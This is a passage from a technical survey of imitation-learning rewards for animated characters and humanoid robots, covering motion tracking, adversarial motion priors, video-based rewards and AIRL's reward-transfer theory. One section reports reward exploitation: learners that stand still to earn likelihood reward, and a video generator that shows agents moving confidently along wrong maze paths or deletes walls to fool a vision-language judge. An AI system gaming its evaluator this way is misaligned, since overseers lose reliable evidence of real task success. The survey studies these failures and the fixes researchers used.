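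Tracking remains more accurate for a single clip. Peng and colleagues compared AMP with *DeepMimic*'s tracking method on 20 motions, after aligning the timing of each result with the clip. Tracking had the smaller average error in joint positions on 18 of them, while AMP did better on a spin and a side flip. For walking, the errors were 1.8 cm with tracking and 3.0 cm with AMP, and for a backflip they were 7.6 cm and 15.0 cm.

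AMP failed to learn the front flip, and the character instead shuffled forward to avoid falling. The style reward may have encouraged this because, like GAIL's reward, it includes a survival bonus. A tracking method can stop an episode when the character strays too far from its target frame, but AMP can't do this because it has no target frame.

The other main failure is *mode collapse*, in which the policy imitates only a small part of a varied dataset. Suppose the two loops of Motion #84 took equally long, and a learner trained only on the style reward kept curving left. It would produce the left-curving pairs twice as often as the demonstrator. The ideal discriminator would score those pairs −1/3, giving a reward of 0.56, while pairs from the missing right-hand curve would earn close to 1. The ideal reward therefore encourages variety, but the learner has to try a right-hand curve to discover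 the higher reward, and its first attempts may be poor enough to earn less than the left-hand curve it already produces well.

### Motion trackers and retargeting for humanoid robots

*DeepMimic* and AMP were first tested only in simulation. Physical robots have noisy sensors, limited motors and dynamics that the simulator does not reproduce exactly. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the tracking reward to a real humanoid robot, which performed jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels. The same settings worked for recordings lasting several minutes.

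BeyondMimic compares the positions, orientations and velocities of selected body parts with those in a frame of the reference motion. Because a real robot drifts, the program moves the reference horizontally to the robot's position and turns it to face the same way. The robot can then keep the style of the motion without returning to the exact path, though designers can add a separate reward for following that path. The policy still needs a time index, which it gets from the reference's joint angles and velocities.

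A reward for following the path can also cause problems. *RoSHI* (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with BeyondMimic's reward on motions recorded with a wearable suit. In highly dynamic motions, the robot often moved faster than the demonstrator, closer to its physical limits. The paper attributes this to the robot having to cover the same distance as the person.

As datasets have grown, researchers have also worked to make retargeting faster and more reliable. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (Marew, Park and colleagues, 2026) processes up to 9,156 frames per second, with constraints that reduce self-collisions and keep the feet from sinking into the floor. A separate stage checks the dynamics of the result. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) cleans up its data by training policies to track the retargeted motions in a physics simulator. The simulated robot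 can't jump from one pose to another, so its recorded movements are physically consistent. These movements are then used to train a network that converts human motion directly into robot motion. Such corrections also change the demonstration, so a reward computed from it measures similarity to a robot's version of the human's movement.

### Torque, energy and jerky control

Neither form of reward depends on how the learner produces the motion, so the missing actions become a problem again when designers have to choose motor commands. The policies of Merel and colleagues choose torques directly. In *DeepMimic*, AMP and BeyondMimic, the policy instead sends a target angle to each joint, and a simple controller turns it into a torque:

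torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

These commands are angles, like the data, but the recorded angles are not the right commands. To hold a knee still against a load of 40 newton-metres with a stiffness of 80 newton-metres per radian, the policy must set a target 0.5 radians away from the desired angle. With ten times the stiffness, the gap shrinks to 0.05 radians, and the recorded angles nearly work as commands. Simulated characters often use high stiffness for this reason. Liao and colleagues chose low stiffness because high stiffness amplifies sensor noise and makes the robot worse at absorbing impacts.

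A tracking reward also allows wasteful control. Suppose a character follows its clip perfectly, except that one lower leg vibrates 15 times a second by 0.02 radians, about one degree. I estimate that a lower leg has a moment of inertia of about 0.3 kg·m², so the vibration needs torques of up to about 53 newton-metres.

 *DeepMimic*'s reward would fall by less than 2%, mostly through the velocity term. A real motor might overheat or break.

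Simulated characters can do without a penalty on torque, and neither *DeepMimic* nor AMP includes one in its imitation reward. For robots, designers usually add penalties by hand. BeyondMimic has three, for approaching joint limits, collisions between body parts and abrupt changes in the commands. Liao and colleagues kept the number small so that the penalties would not hurt tracking. *MimicAll* (2026), which trains trackers for several humanoids, also penalizes joint velocity.

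Only one of BeyondMimic's three penalties, the one on abrupt changes, depends directly on the actions. This *action-rate penalty* is the squared change in the commands from one step to the next. *PHUMA* (2025) gives its weight as 0.1, and *∇Mimic* (2026), which follows BeyondMimic's reward, uses the same value. In BeyondMimic, one unit of command corresponds to a quarter of a joint's maximum torque. If all 29 joint commands of a G1 changed by one unit, the penalty would be 2.9, while the maximum tracking reward on the same scale is 5.

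The action-rate penalty discourages vibration but not steady effort. A robot that constantly presses its feet apart against the floor incurs no penalty, because its commands do not change. Likewise, the penalty would not affect a learner on the ring that always takes forceful steps. Discouraging force requires a penalty on torque or energy, whose size the designer again has to choose.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, tested whether motion data could replace such penalties. They retargeted 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd to the A1, a four-legged robot, and trained three kinds of policy to move at a commanded velocity:

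- With only the task reward, the simulated robot vibrated its legs at high speed with large torques. The researchers considered this too violent to try on the real robot.
- With 13 hand-written style terms, most of them penalties on unwanted behavior, the robot moved acceptably but used more energy than with AMP.
- With AMP's style reward and no separate penalties, it followed the commanded speeds with the lowest energy cost. This policy also worked on the real robot, which changed gait with speed.

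A reward on motion can therefore discourage wasteful control without any information about torque, because the discriminator receives joint velocities and a vibrating leg has velocities that a dog's leg never has. But the first policy lacked both motion data and penalties, so the experiment does not show what penalties would add to AMP. The energy measure also counts only the motors' positive mechanical power. A motor that holds a torque without moving does no mechanical work, so this measure would miss the energy used by a robot whose legs strain against each other while it stands still.

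### Putting forces and actions back

Some successors to AMP add the missing physical quantities to the discriminator's input. *ADP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) replaces poses with the robot's momentum, the forces on its feet and the timing of its steps. Motion capture clips do not contain these forces, so the reference data comes from an optimizer that plans walking and running for a simplified model of the robot. In simulation, its policies withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than AMP's at the same 80% success rate, and recovered in about half the time. Trials on a real G1 were only qualitative.

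The reward favors small forces because the designers made low force one of the optimizer's criteria. The same would be true if muscle forces were estimated by minimizing effort. ADP's reward also includes separate regularization terms.

Other successors stay closer to the original. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies motion priors selectively to different gaits, while *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) makes the prior depend on the robot's state.

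Once a policy can track a clip, it produces actions that can be recorded. BeyondMimic uses its tracking policies to train a diffusion model on states and actions together. At run time, designers can steer this model with a simple cost function, such as one for avoiding an obstacle or following a joystick. *ULTRA* (2026) first uses reinforcement learning to turn human clips into physically consistent motions for a G1. A teacher policy with full information learns to track these motions, and a student policy then learns from the teacher to act using the robot's real sensors.

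Unlike motion capture, these later stages record actions, but they are the robot's actions. They depend on its tracking reward, its motors and the penalties its designers chose. A state-action reward fitted to them would describe the tracking policy's treatment of effort, which could differ from the original walker's.

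## Rewards from video

Video is much easier to collect than motion capture, but a reward defined on states or state pairs cannot take video frames as input, because they are images rather than states. Motion #84, for example, contains the walker's joint angles, while a phone video of the same walk would contain only pixels.

### What an image leaves out

A single video frame doesn't show everything that determines what happens next. It doesn't show velocity, so a leg swinging forward looks the same as a leg swinging back. It also doesn't show contact forces or anything hidden from the camera, such as the far leg when the near one passes in front of it. The frame does include details that have no effect on the walk, such as the camera angle, the wallpaper and the walker's clothes.

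This situation is formally a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment has a state s but the learner receives only an observation o that depends on s. A reward from video is therefore a function of the last few observations, or of features that a network computes from them. Stacking frames restores part of the state, because two frames show speed and three show how speed changes.

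Stacking frames cannot recover information that the camera does not record. Suppose a distant camera films the ring edge-on, so that position 4 lies directly behind position 2 and the two look alike. The clockwise demonstrator passes through 1, 2, 3 and 4, and appears on the left, in the middle, on the right and in the middle again. A counterclockwise learner passes through 1, 4, 3 and 2 and produces the same film, so no reward computed from these frames can distinguish the two directions, however many frames it uses.

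Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues (2018), in *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a condition that rules this out. Write g for the function that turns a state into an image, I = g(s). If no two states produce the same image, each pair of images corresponds to exactly one pair of states and is equally frequent. The density ratios are then equal, and so are the ideal discriminators:

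D*(I,I') = D*(s,s')

In that case, a discriminator trained on video frames loses nothing compared with one trained on state pairs. Chaudhury and colleagues mention two exceptions. An object may hide the body, or something may grow as it moves away from the camera, so that its image stays the same size.

The condition is stricter than it looks because their states include joint velocities, and two states with the same angles but different velocities give the same still image. They note that it is enough if each pair of images determines a pair of states. But two frames show only the velocity between them, not the velocity before the first, so determining both states generally requires a third frame.

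### A discriminator on stacks of frames

The image version of GAIfO uses three frames for this purpose. Torabi and colleagues kept the training loop and changed the inputs of the two networks, which also gained convolutional layers for processing images:

- The policy receives the last four grayscale frames and returns an action.
- The discriminator receives three successive frames, ending with the one that follows the action. Its output becomes the reward.

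The demonstrators had learned from the true reward and full state information, but the imitation learners received only video of them. For comparison, Torabi and colleagues used TRPO to train a policy on the true reward with only images as input. GAIfO did much better than behavioral cloning from observation and time-contrastive networks. It matched the image-based TRPO policy but did not reach the demonstrators' level.

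They suggest that the remaining gap may be due to a fundamental limitation of learning from images. The comparison indicates that GAIfO's learned reward was not the main obstacle, but a better learning algorithm might perform better with the same images. Later learners that received only pixels, described below, came close to their demonstrators on a range of simulated control tasks.

Chaudhury and colleagues tested a similar discriminator on pairs of color frames, although their policy received the learner's true joint angles and speeds. The table shows some of their scores. The last two methods in the table reward the learner for keeping its frame close to the demonstrator's at the same time step, measured in learned features or raw pixels.

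| Task and number of demonstrations | GAIL (states and actions) | Video discriminator | Feature distance | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1 | 3,607 | 3,054 | 619 | 1,012 |
| Hopper, 25 | 3,734 | 2,812 | 606 | 990 |
| Walker2D, 1 | 5,674 | 2,506 | 748 | 537 |
| Walker2D, 25 | 5,597 | 5,606 | 3,356 | 496 |

On Walker2D, the video discriminator performed about as well as GAIL with 25 demonstrations, but scored less than half as much with one. On Hopper, it scored 15% to 28% lower than GAIL. The paper nevertheless describes its performance as similar to GAIL's. The theorem applies to ideal discriminators, while a real one has to learn from a limited number of images.

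When the researchers simulated a shaking camera by cropping each frame at random, two frames were no longer enough for Walker2D, but three worked. They also trained a learner on a YouTube video of a simulated two-legged walker, after cropping out text and window borders. The learner did as well as a policy trained on the true reward, although the researchers did not know the video's frame rate. This was much easier than learning from a film of a person, because the video showed the same simulated body that the learner controlled.

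### Estimating the body's state first

Learning from images also takes more practice. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer* (Karnan, Torabi and colleagues, 2022) reports that on Hopper, a method that used video demonstrations needed over three times as many steps as one that used the demonstrator's joint angles and speeds. The paper's method, VGAIfO-SO, estimates joint angles and speeds from the video before the discriminator makes its comparison.

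This is possible because the learner can measure its own joints while a camera films it. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts, using its measured joint angles and speeds as the policy's input. The program stores each state s with three successive frames O.
2. A network called the *state observer* trains on these examples to estimate s from O, by minimizing the squared error.
3. The discriminator trains on pairs of estimated states, computed from the learner's frames and from the demonstrator's.
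4. The policy trains on the discriminator's reward.

The program uses estimated states for the learner as well, even though it has the true ones, because this worked better. A likely reason is that the discriminator could otherwise distinguish the demonstrator from the learner by the observer's errors.

Karnan and colleagues compared methods on six simulated tasks, with two million training steps and ten runs each. VGAIfO-SO beat an earlier video method and time-contrastive networks on all six. It came close to GAIfO given the demonstrator's true states on two pendulum tasks and Hopper, but trailed it on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. The observer's error on the demonstrator's frames fell during training even though it never trained on them, presumably because the learner's movements came to resemble the demonstrator's.

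When the frames are ambiguous, though, the observer's estimate depends on how the learner moves. If the learner always walks counterclockwise around the ring, then in its edge-on practice film, a move from the left to the middle always ends at position 4. The observer therefore estimates that the demonstrator is moving counterclockwise too, and the discriminator finds no difference for the learner to correct. If the learner instead goes both ways equally often, minimizing the squared error produces the average of positions 2 and 4, a point in the middle of the ring that is never occupied. Inverse dynamics models have the same problem, because their estimates of the demonstrator's actions also depend on the learner's behavior.

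The method also assumes that the learner's body state contains everything relevant to the task. A robot's joint sensors do not measure the position of a cup, so a reward for lifting the cup would need a state that includes the cup's position. Karnan and colleagues tested only locomotion, which was their main interest. They also assumed that the demonstrator and learner look alike and that the camera films both from the same viewpoint.

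### Distance in a learned feature space

A simpler approach is to reward the learner for looking like the demonstrator at the same time step. Raw pixel differences measure this resemblance poorly. Once a leg in one image no longer overlaps the leg in the other, moving it further away hardly changes the difference, so the reward doesn't show which way the leg should move.

*Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) learns a better measure from unlabeled video. A network φ turns each frame into a list of numbers and trains on three frames at a time: an anchor a, a positive p and a negative n. The *triplet loss* is

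max(0, ‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖² + margin),

which is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by the required margin. In the multi-view version, a and p show the same moment from two cameras, while n shows a different moment from the anchor's camera. The features therefore have to ignore the viewpoint and represent what changes over time, such as the pose of the body or the contact between a hand and an object. The single-view version uses a nearby frame of the same video as the positive and a distant one as the negative.

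The reward at time t is higher the closer φ(oₜ) is to the features of the demonstrator's frame at time t, so the learner and demonstrator must stay synchronized. Suppose the demonstrator walks around the ring from position 1 and the learner copies the walk perfectly but starts one step late. The learner matches the first frame and is then always one position behind. A learner that stands still at position 1 matches a quarter of the frames, so it would earn more from a reward for exact matches than the learner that walks correctly.

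Karnan and colleagues found that this method performed far worse than the demonstrator on their six tasks. In Chaudhury and colleagues' experiments, its Walker2D score varied between 629 and 3,660 with no clear relation to the number of demonstrations. Both groups tested the single-view version on locomotion, whereas *Time-Contrastive Networks* studied imitation of poses and object interactions filmed from several viewpoints. The results are therefore stronger evidence against fixed timing in repetitive tasks than against learned features in general.

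A reward that ignores the time index and compares each of the learner's frames with the best-fitting demonstrated frame would give full marks to a counterclockwise learner on the ring. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang et al., 2025) shows that matching individual frames does not enforce their order. The paper's reward, ORCA, estimates the probability that the learner has covered the demonstrated frames in the right order, at any pace. The learner that starts late needs five frames to cover positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and the counterclockwise learner needs ten.

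When the timing of the demonstrations did not match the learner's, ORCA achieved an average normalized return of 0.50 on Meta-world, a set of robot arm tasks, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. On a simulated humanoid, ORCA's average return was 43.3, compared with 6.55 for the best frame-matching method.

*TimeRewarder* (2025) also avoids a fixed schedule. It learns how far apart in time two frames of a demonstration are and turns this into a reward for progress. The learner also receives a task-completion signal, which a person or a vision-language model can supply. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the demonstration with a goal video generated from a written description. The reward is the correlation between the features of this video and those of the learner's video. This removes the need to film anyone, but the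 generated video may show the task incorrectly, and the learner would then imitate the error.

### The likelihood of the next frame

A model that predicts what the demonstrator's video will show next can also judge the learner's video. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, built their method VIPER on this idea:

1. A network compresses each frame to a grid of codes from a fixed list of 1,024. The grid is 8 by 8 or 16 by 16, depending on the task.
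2. A second network trains on the demonstrator's videos to predict the next frame's codes from the frames before it.
3. Both networks stay fixed while the learner practices. Each step earns the log probability of the frame that follows:

r = ln p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ)

4. The program adds an exploration bonus, and a reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the total.

VIPER's reward is closely related to adversarial imitation. The log density ratio from GAIL is log ρ_E − log ρ_π, and VIPER's reward corresponds to the first term, applied to frames. The second term rewards the learner for variety, and VIPER replaces it with an exploration bonus. Because the video model trains only on the demonstrator's videos, VIPER doesn't train two networks against each other, and the model's part of the reward does not change as the learner improves.

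VIPER learned 28 tasks from pixels: 15 control tasks, seven Atari games and six robot arm tasks. It came close to the demonstrators on the control tasks, even though the demonstrators had learned from the true reward with full state information. On the arm tasks, it did better than a policy trained on the true reward, which arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions.

VIPER also outperformed an image-based version of AMP's discriminator. AMP did much worse with videos of all the tasks than with videos of one task, perhaps because the discriminator came to reject every frame of the current task. VIPER used a single video model for each of the three groups of tasks, at least in the control tasks and games.

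Escontrela and colleagues also trained the video model on videos of two robot arms, with 30 tasks for one and 23 for the other. Using rewards from this model, one arm learned a policy for a task that only the other had demonstrated. This is promising, but it is one task, and both arms were in the training videos.

Rewarding a learner whose body appears in none of the demonstrations is harder. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) changed the learner's color on eight tasks and separately thickened its body on three of them. VIPER still performed reasonably after the color change, but its performance collapsed after the body change. Their method, XIPER, first translates the learner's frames into the demonstrator's appearance and then computes the likelihood. The translator trains on 50 episodes of random movement per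 task from each body and doesn't require paired images.

Averaged over three training runs, XIPER did better than VIPER and two adversarial methods on most tasks. The paper reports nine out of twelve, but its eight tests with a new color and three with a new body add up to eleven. With a moderately worse translator, XIPER did just as well on some locomotion tasks but failed completely at balancing a pole, where a small error in the apparent angle matters. On a real robot arm, XIPER's reward closely followed the true reward after training on simulated demonstrations, but Yang and colleagues have not yet trained a real robot with it.

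Other methods use different outputs of a video model. Diffusion Reward bases its reward on the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) uses a generated video as a plan, and the learner infers the necessary actions from its own practice.

### Earning the reward without doing the task

A likelihood reward has a weakness that a small calculation makes clear. Suppose a camera films the ring from above so fast that the demonstrator moves on in only one frame out of ten, at random times. Given one frame, the model predicts the same position with probability 0.9 and the next position with probability 0.1. A learner that moves just as the demonstrator does earns on average

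0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33

per frame. A learner that never moves earns ln 0.9 = −0.11. Standing still is the more profitable behavior, although the demonstrator never stops for long.

This happened to VIPER on the robot arm tasks. The video model assigned high likelihoods to stationary arms, and the learned policies rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect this was because the demonstrated arms started slowly and moved very little between frames. They solved the problem by using only every fourth frame, both to train the model and to compute the reward. On the ring, keeping every tenth frame lowers the probability of seeing the same position from 90% to 36%. The next position has a probability of 39%, so moving gets a higher reward than staying still.

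The exploration bonus addresses the same weakness. In theory it should be the entropy of the learner's own behavior, which is 0.33 for the learner that moves like the demonstrator and 0 for the one that stands still. Adding it brings their totals to 0 and −0.11, so imitation scores higher. In practice, VIPER uses a substitute that rewards novelty, such as the disagreement among several models of the dynamics. Without any bonus, its policies collapsed. In XIPER, removing the bonus improved some tasks but seriously harmed others, including one in which a two-legged robot must run.

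How the model represents time also matters. Escontrela and colleagues tried a model that predicts a single future instead of assigning probabilities to possible futures. It could not predict accurately more than a few steps ahead, and learners often settled into a stationary pose that it scored highly. A model that scores each frame without context would have the same effect on many tasks, since a learner could score highly by holding one typical pose. Longer contexts improved performance up to a point.

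Likelihood rewards also depend on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the learner's skill. In the Pong videos, the demonstrators never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was always zero. The learner's behavior tended to become erratic once the opponent scored. The reward adds up the log probabilities of all 256 codes in an Atari frame. If an unfamiliar digit affected four codes and each had a probability of 1%, the reward for that frame would fall by about 18 points, however well the learner was playing. Masking the scoreboard before training the model made the policies more stable.

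The model can also miss a small object that matters. With too few codes per frame, it failed to represent the ball in the game Breakout, so the reward could not depend on the ball. Escontrela and colleagues also warn that if the environment or the demonstrator is unpredictable, the learner may prefer situations where the model's predictions are more certain, even if they are worse for the task. Nobody has a general fix for this, and masking works only if a designer notices which part of the image is causing the problem.

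Some recent systems use a vision-language model to judge from video whether a task succeeded. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such judges handle new tasks better but also hallucinate, which can mislead the learner. The clearest examples of reward exploitation come from training video generators. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a vision-language model scored a generator's videos of an agent solving a maze. The generator learned to show the agent moving smoothly and confidently along wrong paths, and the judge gave these videos high scores.

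Rewards that check the path avoid this mistake, but a generator can still get a high score by removing walls in later frames. *Wan-R1* prevents this with an additional reward term for keeping the maze unchanged. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) found similar failures in generated robot videos, which scored highly although the task had failed. This can easily happen when several scores are averaged. A video that fails the task (0) but scores 0.9 each for physics and appearance averages 0.6, while one that completes the task (1) but scores 0.3 on each of the others averages 0.53. The paper therefore adds gates that keep good secondary scores from making up for a failed task.

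A video generator controls every pixel, so it can earn undeserved reward in ways a robot cannot, such as by deleting a wall. A robot can change what the camera sees only by acting in the world, but it can still move purposefully in the wrong direction or hide a failed grasp behind its arm. A reward model that relies on appearance would reward either behavior.

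## Using the learned reward under different dynamics

If a robot loses the use of a leg, its old gait may fail, but a reward for moving forward is still correct and can train a new gait. However, two rewards that lead to the same behavior under one set of dynamics can lead to different behavior under another.

### Potential-based shaping

Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over a run that never ends, almost all of these additions cancel:

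Σₜ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀)

Each state's potential is added to the total reward when the agent arrives and subtracted when it moves on, so only the first state's potential remains. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy does not change. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which also shows that no other change to the reward has this guarantee when the dynamics are unknown.

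Suppose an agent starts in state S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. Once in A or B, it stays there. Each step in B earns 1, and all other steps earn 0. With γ = 0.9, going to B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going to A is worth 0. Let Φ(B) be 12 and Φ be 0 elsewhere.

| Step | True reward | Shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S to B | 0 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 10.8 |
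| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to B | 1 | 10.8 − 12 = −1.2 | −0.2 |

Going to B now gives a reward of 10.8 immediately and −0.2 at each later step. The later rewards total −1.8, so the sum is still 9.

Next, swap the effects of the two actions, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. The result depends on whether the program stored the shaped reward by action or by next state:

| Form of the stored reward | Total for a (now leads to B) | Total for b (now leads to A) | Learner's choice |
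|---|---|---|---|
| r(s,a) | −1.8 | 10.8 | b, which is wrong |
| r(s,s') | 9 | 0 | a, which is right |

The state-action reward still gives 10.8 for action b, although b now leads to the worthless state. The state-transition reward gives 10.8 for arriving in B, whichever action leads there.

A shaped r(s,s') still transfers less reliably than the true reward. The additions cancel only if the new learner uses the same discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the stored values give 10.8 − 19.8 = −9 for going to B, so the learner chooses A, although B is really worth 99. New dynamics may also produce pairs that the original dynamics never do. If the agent could move from A to B, for example, the correct shaped reward would be 10.8, but a trained network could only extrapolate it. And if the original dynamics are random, a learned r(s,s') may contain the S'-redistribution from the slippery ring, which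 is valid only under the original dynamics.

### Does a robust reward have to be state-only?

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. They prove two theorems for tasks whose true reward depends only on the state:

- If the learned reward is also state-only and leads to the optimal policy under the training dynamics, it equals the true reward plus a constant. It therefore works under all dynamics. This requires the training dynamics to meet a *decomposability condition*, explained below.
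- A reward that is disentangled under all dynamics must be state-only.

The second theorem is too strong as stated. The shaped r(s,s') above is a counterexample. It is not state-only, since it gives 10.8 for moving from S to B and 0 for moving from S to A, but the shaping terms still cancel under any dynamics as long as γ stays the same.

The proof of the second theorem uses only a state-action reward. In the example, the agent earns 1 each time it returns from A to S and loses 1 each time it returns from B. The alternative reward gives the same amounts earlier, when the agent chooses action a or b in S. If the two actions swap effects, an agent optimizing the alternative reward keeps going to B. This shows that a shaped r(s,a) can fail, but it does not rule out a shaped r(s,s').

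The claim is correct for state-action rewards. If all actions in a state have the same effect and the true reward is state-only, then all actions are equally good. A reward r(s,a) agrees with this only if it is the same for every action, which makes it state-only. For state-transition rewards, the claim holds up to shaping. The 1999 theorem shows that an r(s,s') that works under all dynamics can differ from the true reward only by a shaping term and a change of scale.

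Both theorems assume that a reward on single states can describe the task. The ring's reward for going clockwise cannot be written this way, so a state-only reward learned there would be useless unless the state also included velocity.

### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses GAIL's training loop with a discriminator of a special form:

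D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)), where f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here π is the learner's current policy, and g and h are learned functions. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s).

When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator D returns 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but f still varies. Setting D to 0.5 gives exp f = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. For an unrestricted f on the ring, this is log 0.9 = −0.11 for a gentle clockwise step and log 0.1 = −2.30 for a forceful one. The difference is 2.2, the same preference as in the noisy-choice model in the second section.

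In that model, the log probability equals the action's *advantage*, its long-term value minus the value of the state. The advantage is a shaped reward, with the state's value as the potential. If we ignore noise, the values of S, A and B in the example are 9, 0 and 10, so action b has an advantage of 0 and action a has one of −9. A learner that stored these advantages by action would choose b after the swap and end up in A.

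AIRL avoids this by giving g only the current state, so h has to account for everything that depends on the next state. With deterministic dynamics that meet the decomposability condition, g converges to the true reward and h to the value function, each plus a constant. After training, one keeps g and discards h.

Interpreting probabilities as preferences depends on an assumption about the demonstrator. The maximum-entropy model, which AIRL uses, assumes that the demonstrator earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Economists often assume instead that it has a private, random extra reason for each action at each step. Kang proves that, with the right distribution and scale for these extra reasons, both models predict exactly the same behavior, so we cannot tell from recordings which one is true.

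A more basic limitation of AIRL is that it cannot learn from demonstrations without actions, such as Motion #84, even though the reward it would produce takes only states as input. Its discriminator divides by π(a|s), so it needs the action for each of the demonstrator's steps as well as the learner's.

When actions are available, restricting the reward to states can make a large difference. Fu and colleagues generated random tasks with 16 states and four actions, and a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. State-only AIRL recovered this reward and behaved optimally under changed transitions. A version that learned r(s,a) recovered the advantage instead, and did only slightly better than random under the new transitions.

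In a second test, a wall in a small maze was moved after training, so that the agent had to go around the other side. No method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards led the agent along its old path, which was now blocked.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the dynamics stay the same. On HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could use actions.

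### Which training dynamics reveal the reward

The decomposability condition requires all states to be linked to one another. Two states are linked if an agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

The example with S, A and B fails this test. A and B are linked because S leads to both, but nothing leads back to S. Every run spends exactly one step in S, so the reward for S adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot be inferred from the demonstrations. A learned reward of 5 for S is harmless until new dynamics let the agent stay there, where it would collect 50 instead of the 5 + 9 = 14 it would get by going to B. If the agent could have stayed in S during training, S would have been linked to A and B, and this error could not have occurred.

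Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose to replace decomposability with a condition on a matrix. Let P contain the probabilities of moving between states under the optimal policy, let I be the identity matrix, and let |S| be the number of states. They require

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

In plain terms, the policy must eventually lead to the same group of states from every starting point. The paper's example has three states. An agent in the first or third state stays there forever, and an agent in the second moves to each of the three with probability 1/3. All the states are linked, but the agent can end up in either the first or the third, so the rank is 1 instead of 2.

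However, the new condition does not fix the theorem. Zhang and colleagues derive the condition from the matrix γP − I, which has full rank for every γ below 1, so it applies only in the limit as γ approaches 1. Their derivation also averages over actions, which discards the comparison between actions that reveals the reward.

The ring is a counterexample. Suppose the true reward is 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere. One optimal policy goes to position 1 from anywhere and then alternates between 1 and 2, so it satisfies the rank condition. Now add 1 to the reward at even positions and subtract 1 at odd ones. Every step switches between odd and even positions, so all policies with the same start receive the same additions, and the optimal policies do not change. But if new dynamics allow the agent to stand still, the altered reward is 1 per step at positions 2 and 4 and 0 at position 1, so the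 learner stands at 2 or 4 instead of 1. The ring fails the decomposability condition, so checking that condition would reveal the problem.

The three-state example shows that the rank condition is not necessary either. If the probabilities of 1/3 come from a demonstrator choosing among three reliable actions, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant. If they come from random dynamics that no action can influence, the behavior provides no information about the reward even though all the states are linked, so decomposability is not enough when the dynamics are random.

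A condition that covers both cases has to involve actions. Suppose that, in every state, a potential's average over next states is the same for every available action. Shaping with this potential can be part of a state-only reward without affecting behavior. If only constant potentials have this property, the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rank condition holds with high probability when there are many states. They treat the unknown transition probabilities as random numbers, which in the basic case means that every state can lead directly to every other. A walking robot, by contrast, can reach only poses similar to its current one in one step. They also extend the analysis to cases with some prior knowledge, such as the positions of obstacles.

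Both papers attribute AIRL's poor transfer in other studies to the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside it. They recommend PPO for learning the reward and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses past data, for training under the new dynamics. Zhang and colleagues' first paper tested this on three maze changes and two changes to the Ant robot, one of which doubled the length of its legs. Over five runs each, PPO followed by SAC did best overall, and rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

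Their explanation is that SAC's bonus for random behavior adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the old dynamics. But this assumes that the demonstrator received no such bonus. Fu and colleagues assume that it did, in which case the extra terms cancel. The practical advice may still be sound even if this explanation is wrong.

### Why a finished discriminator is not a reusable reward

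AIRL's g is meant to be reused after training, whereas the discriminators in GAIL and GAIfO converge to a constant output on the learner's and demonstrator's data. Outside that data, their output may be arbitrary. Suppose GAIfO has converged on the ring, so that both agents always go clockwise. Counterclockwise pairs now appear in neither dataset, so further training doesn't keep their scores low. If the network's output for them drifts to 0.6, a counterclockwise step earns −log 0.4 = 0.92, while a clockwise step earns −log 0.5 = 0.69. The existing policy may be unaffected because it never goes counterclockwise, but a new learner that starts with random steps would find the higher reward and learn to go counterclockwise.

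Fu and colleagues describe the same problem as the reward "forgetting" what an earlier policy learned from it. To reduce it, they train the discriminator on the learner's data from the last 20 iterations as well as the current one. On the ring, this would keep counterclockwise pairs among the negative examples for longer.

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to the order of optimization in *f-IRL*. In GAIL, the best discriminator depends on the current policy and changes with it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the policy instead depends on the reward, and the goal is to find a fixed reward whose best policy matches the demonstrator.

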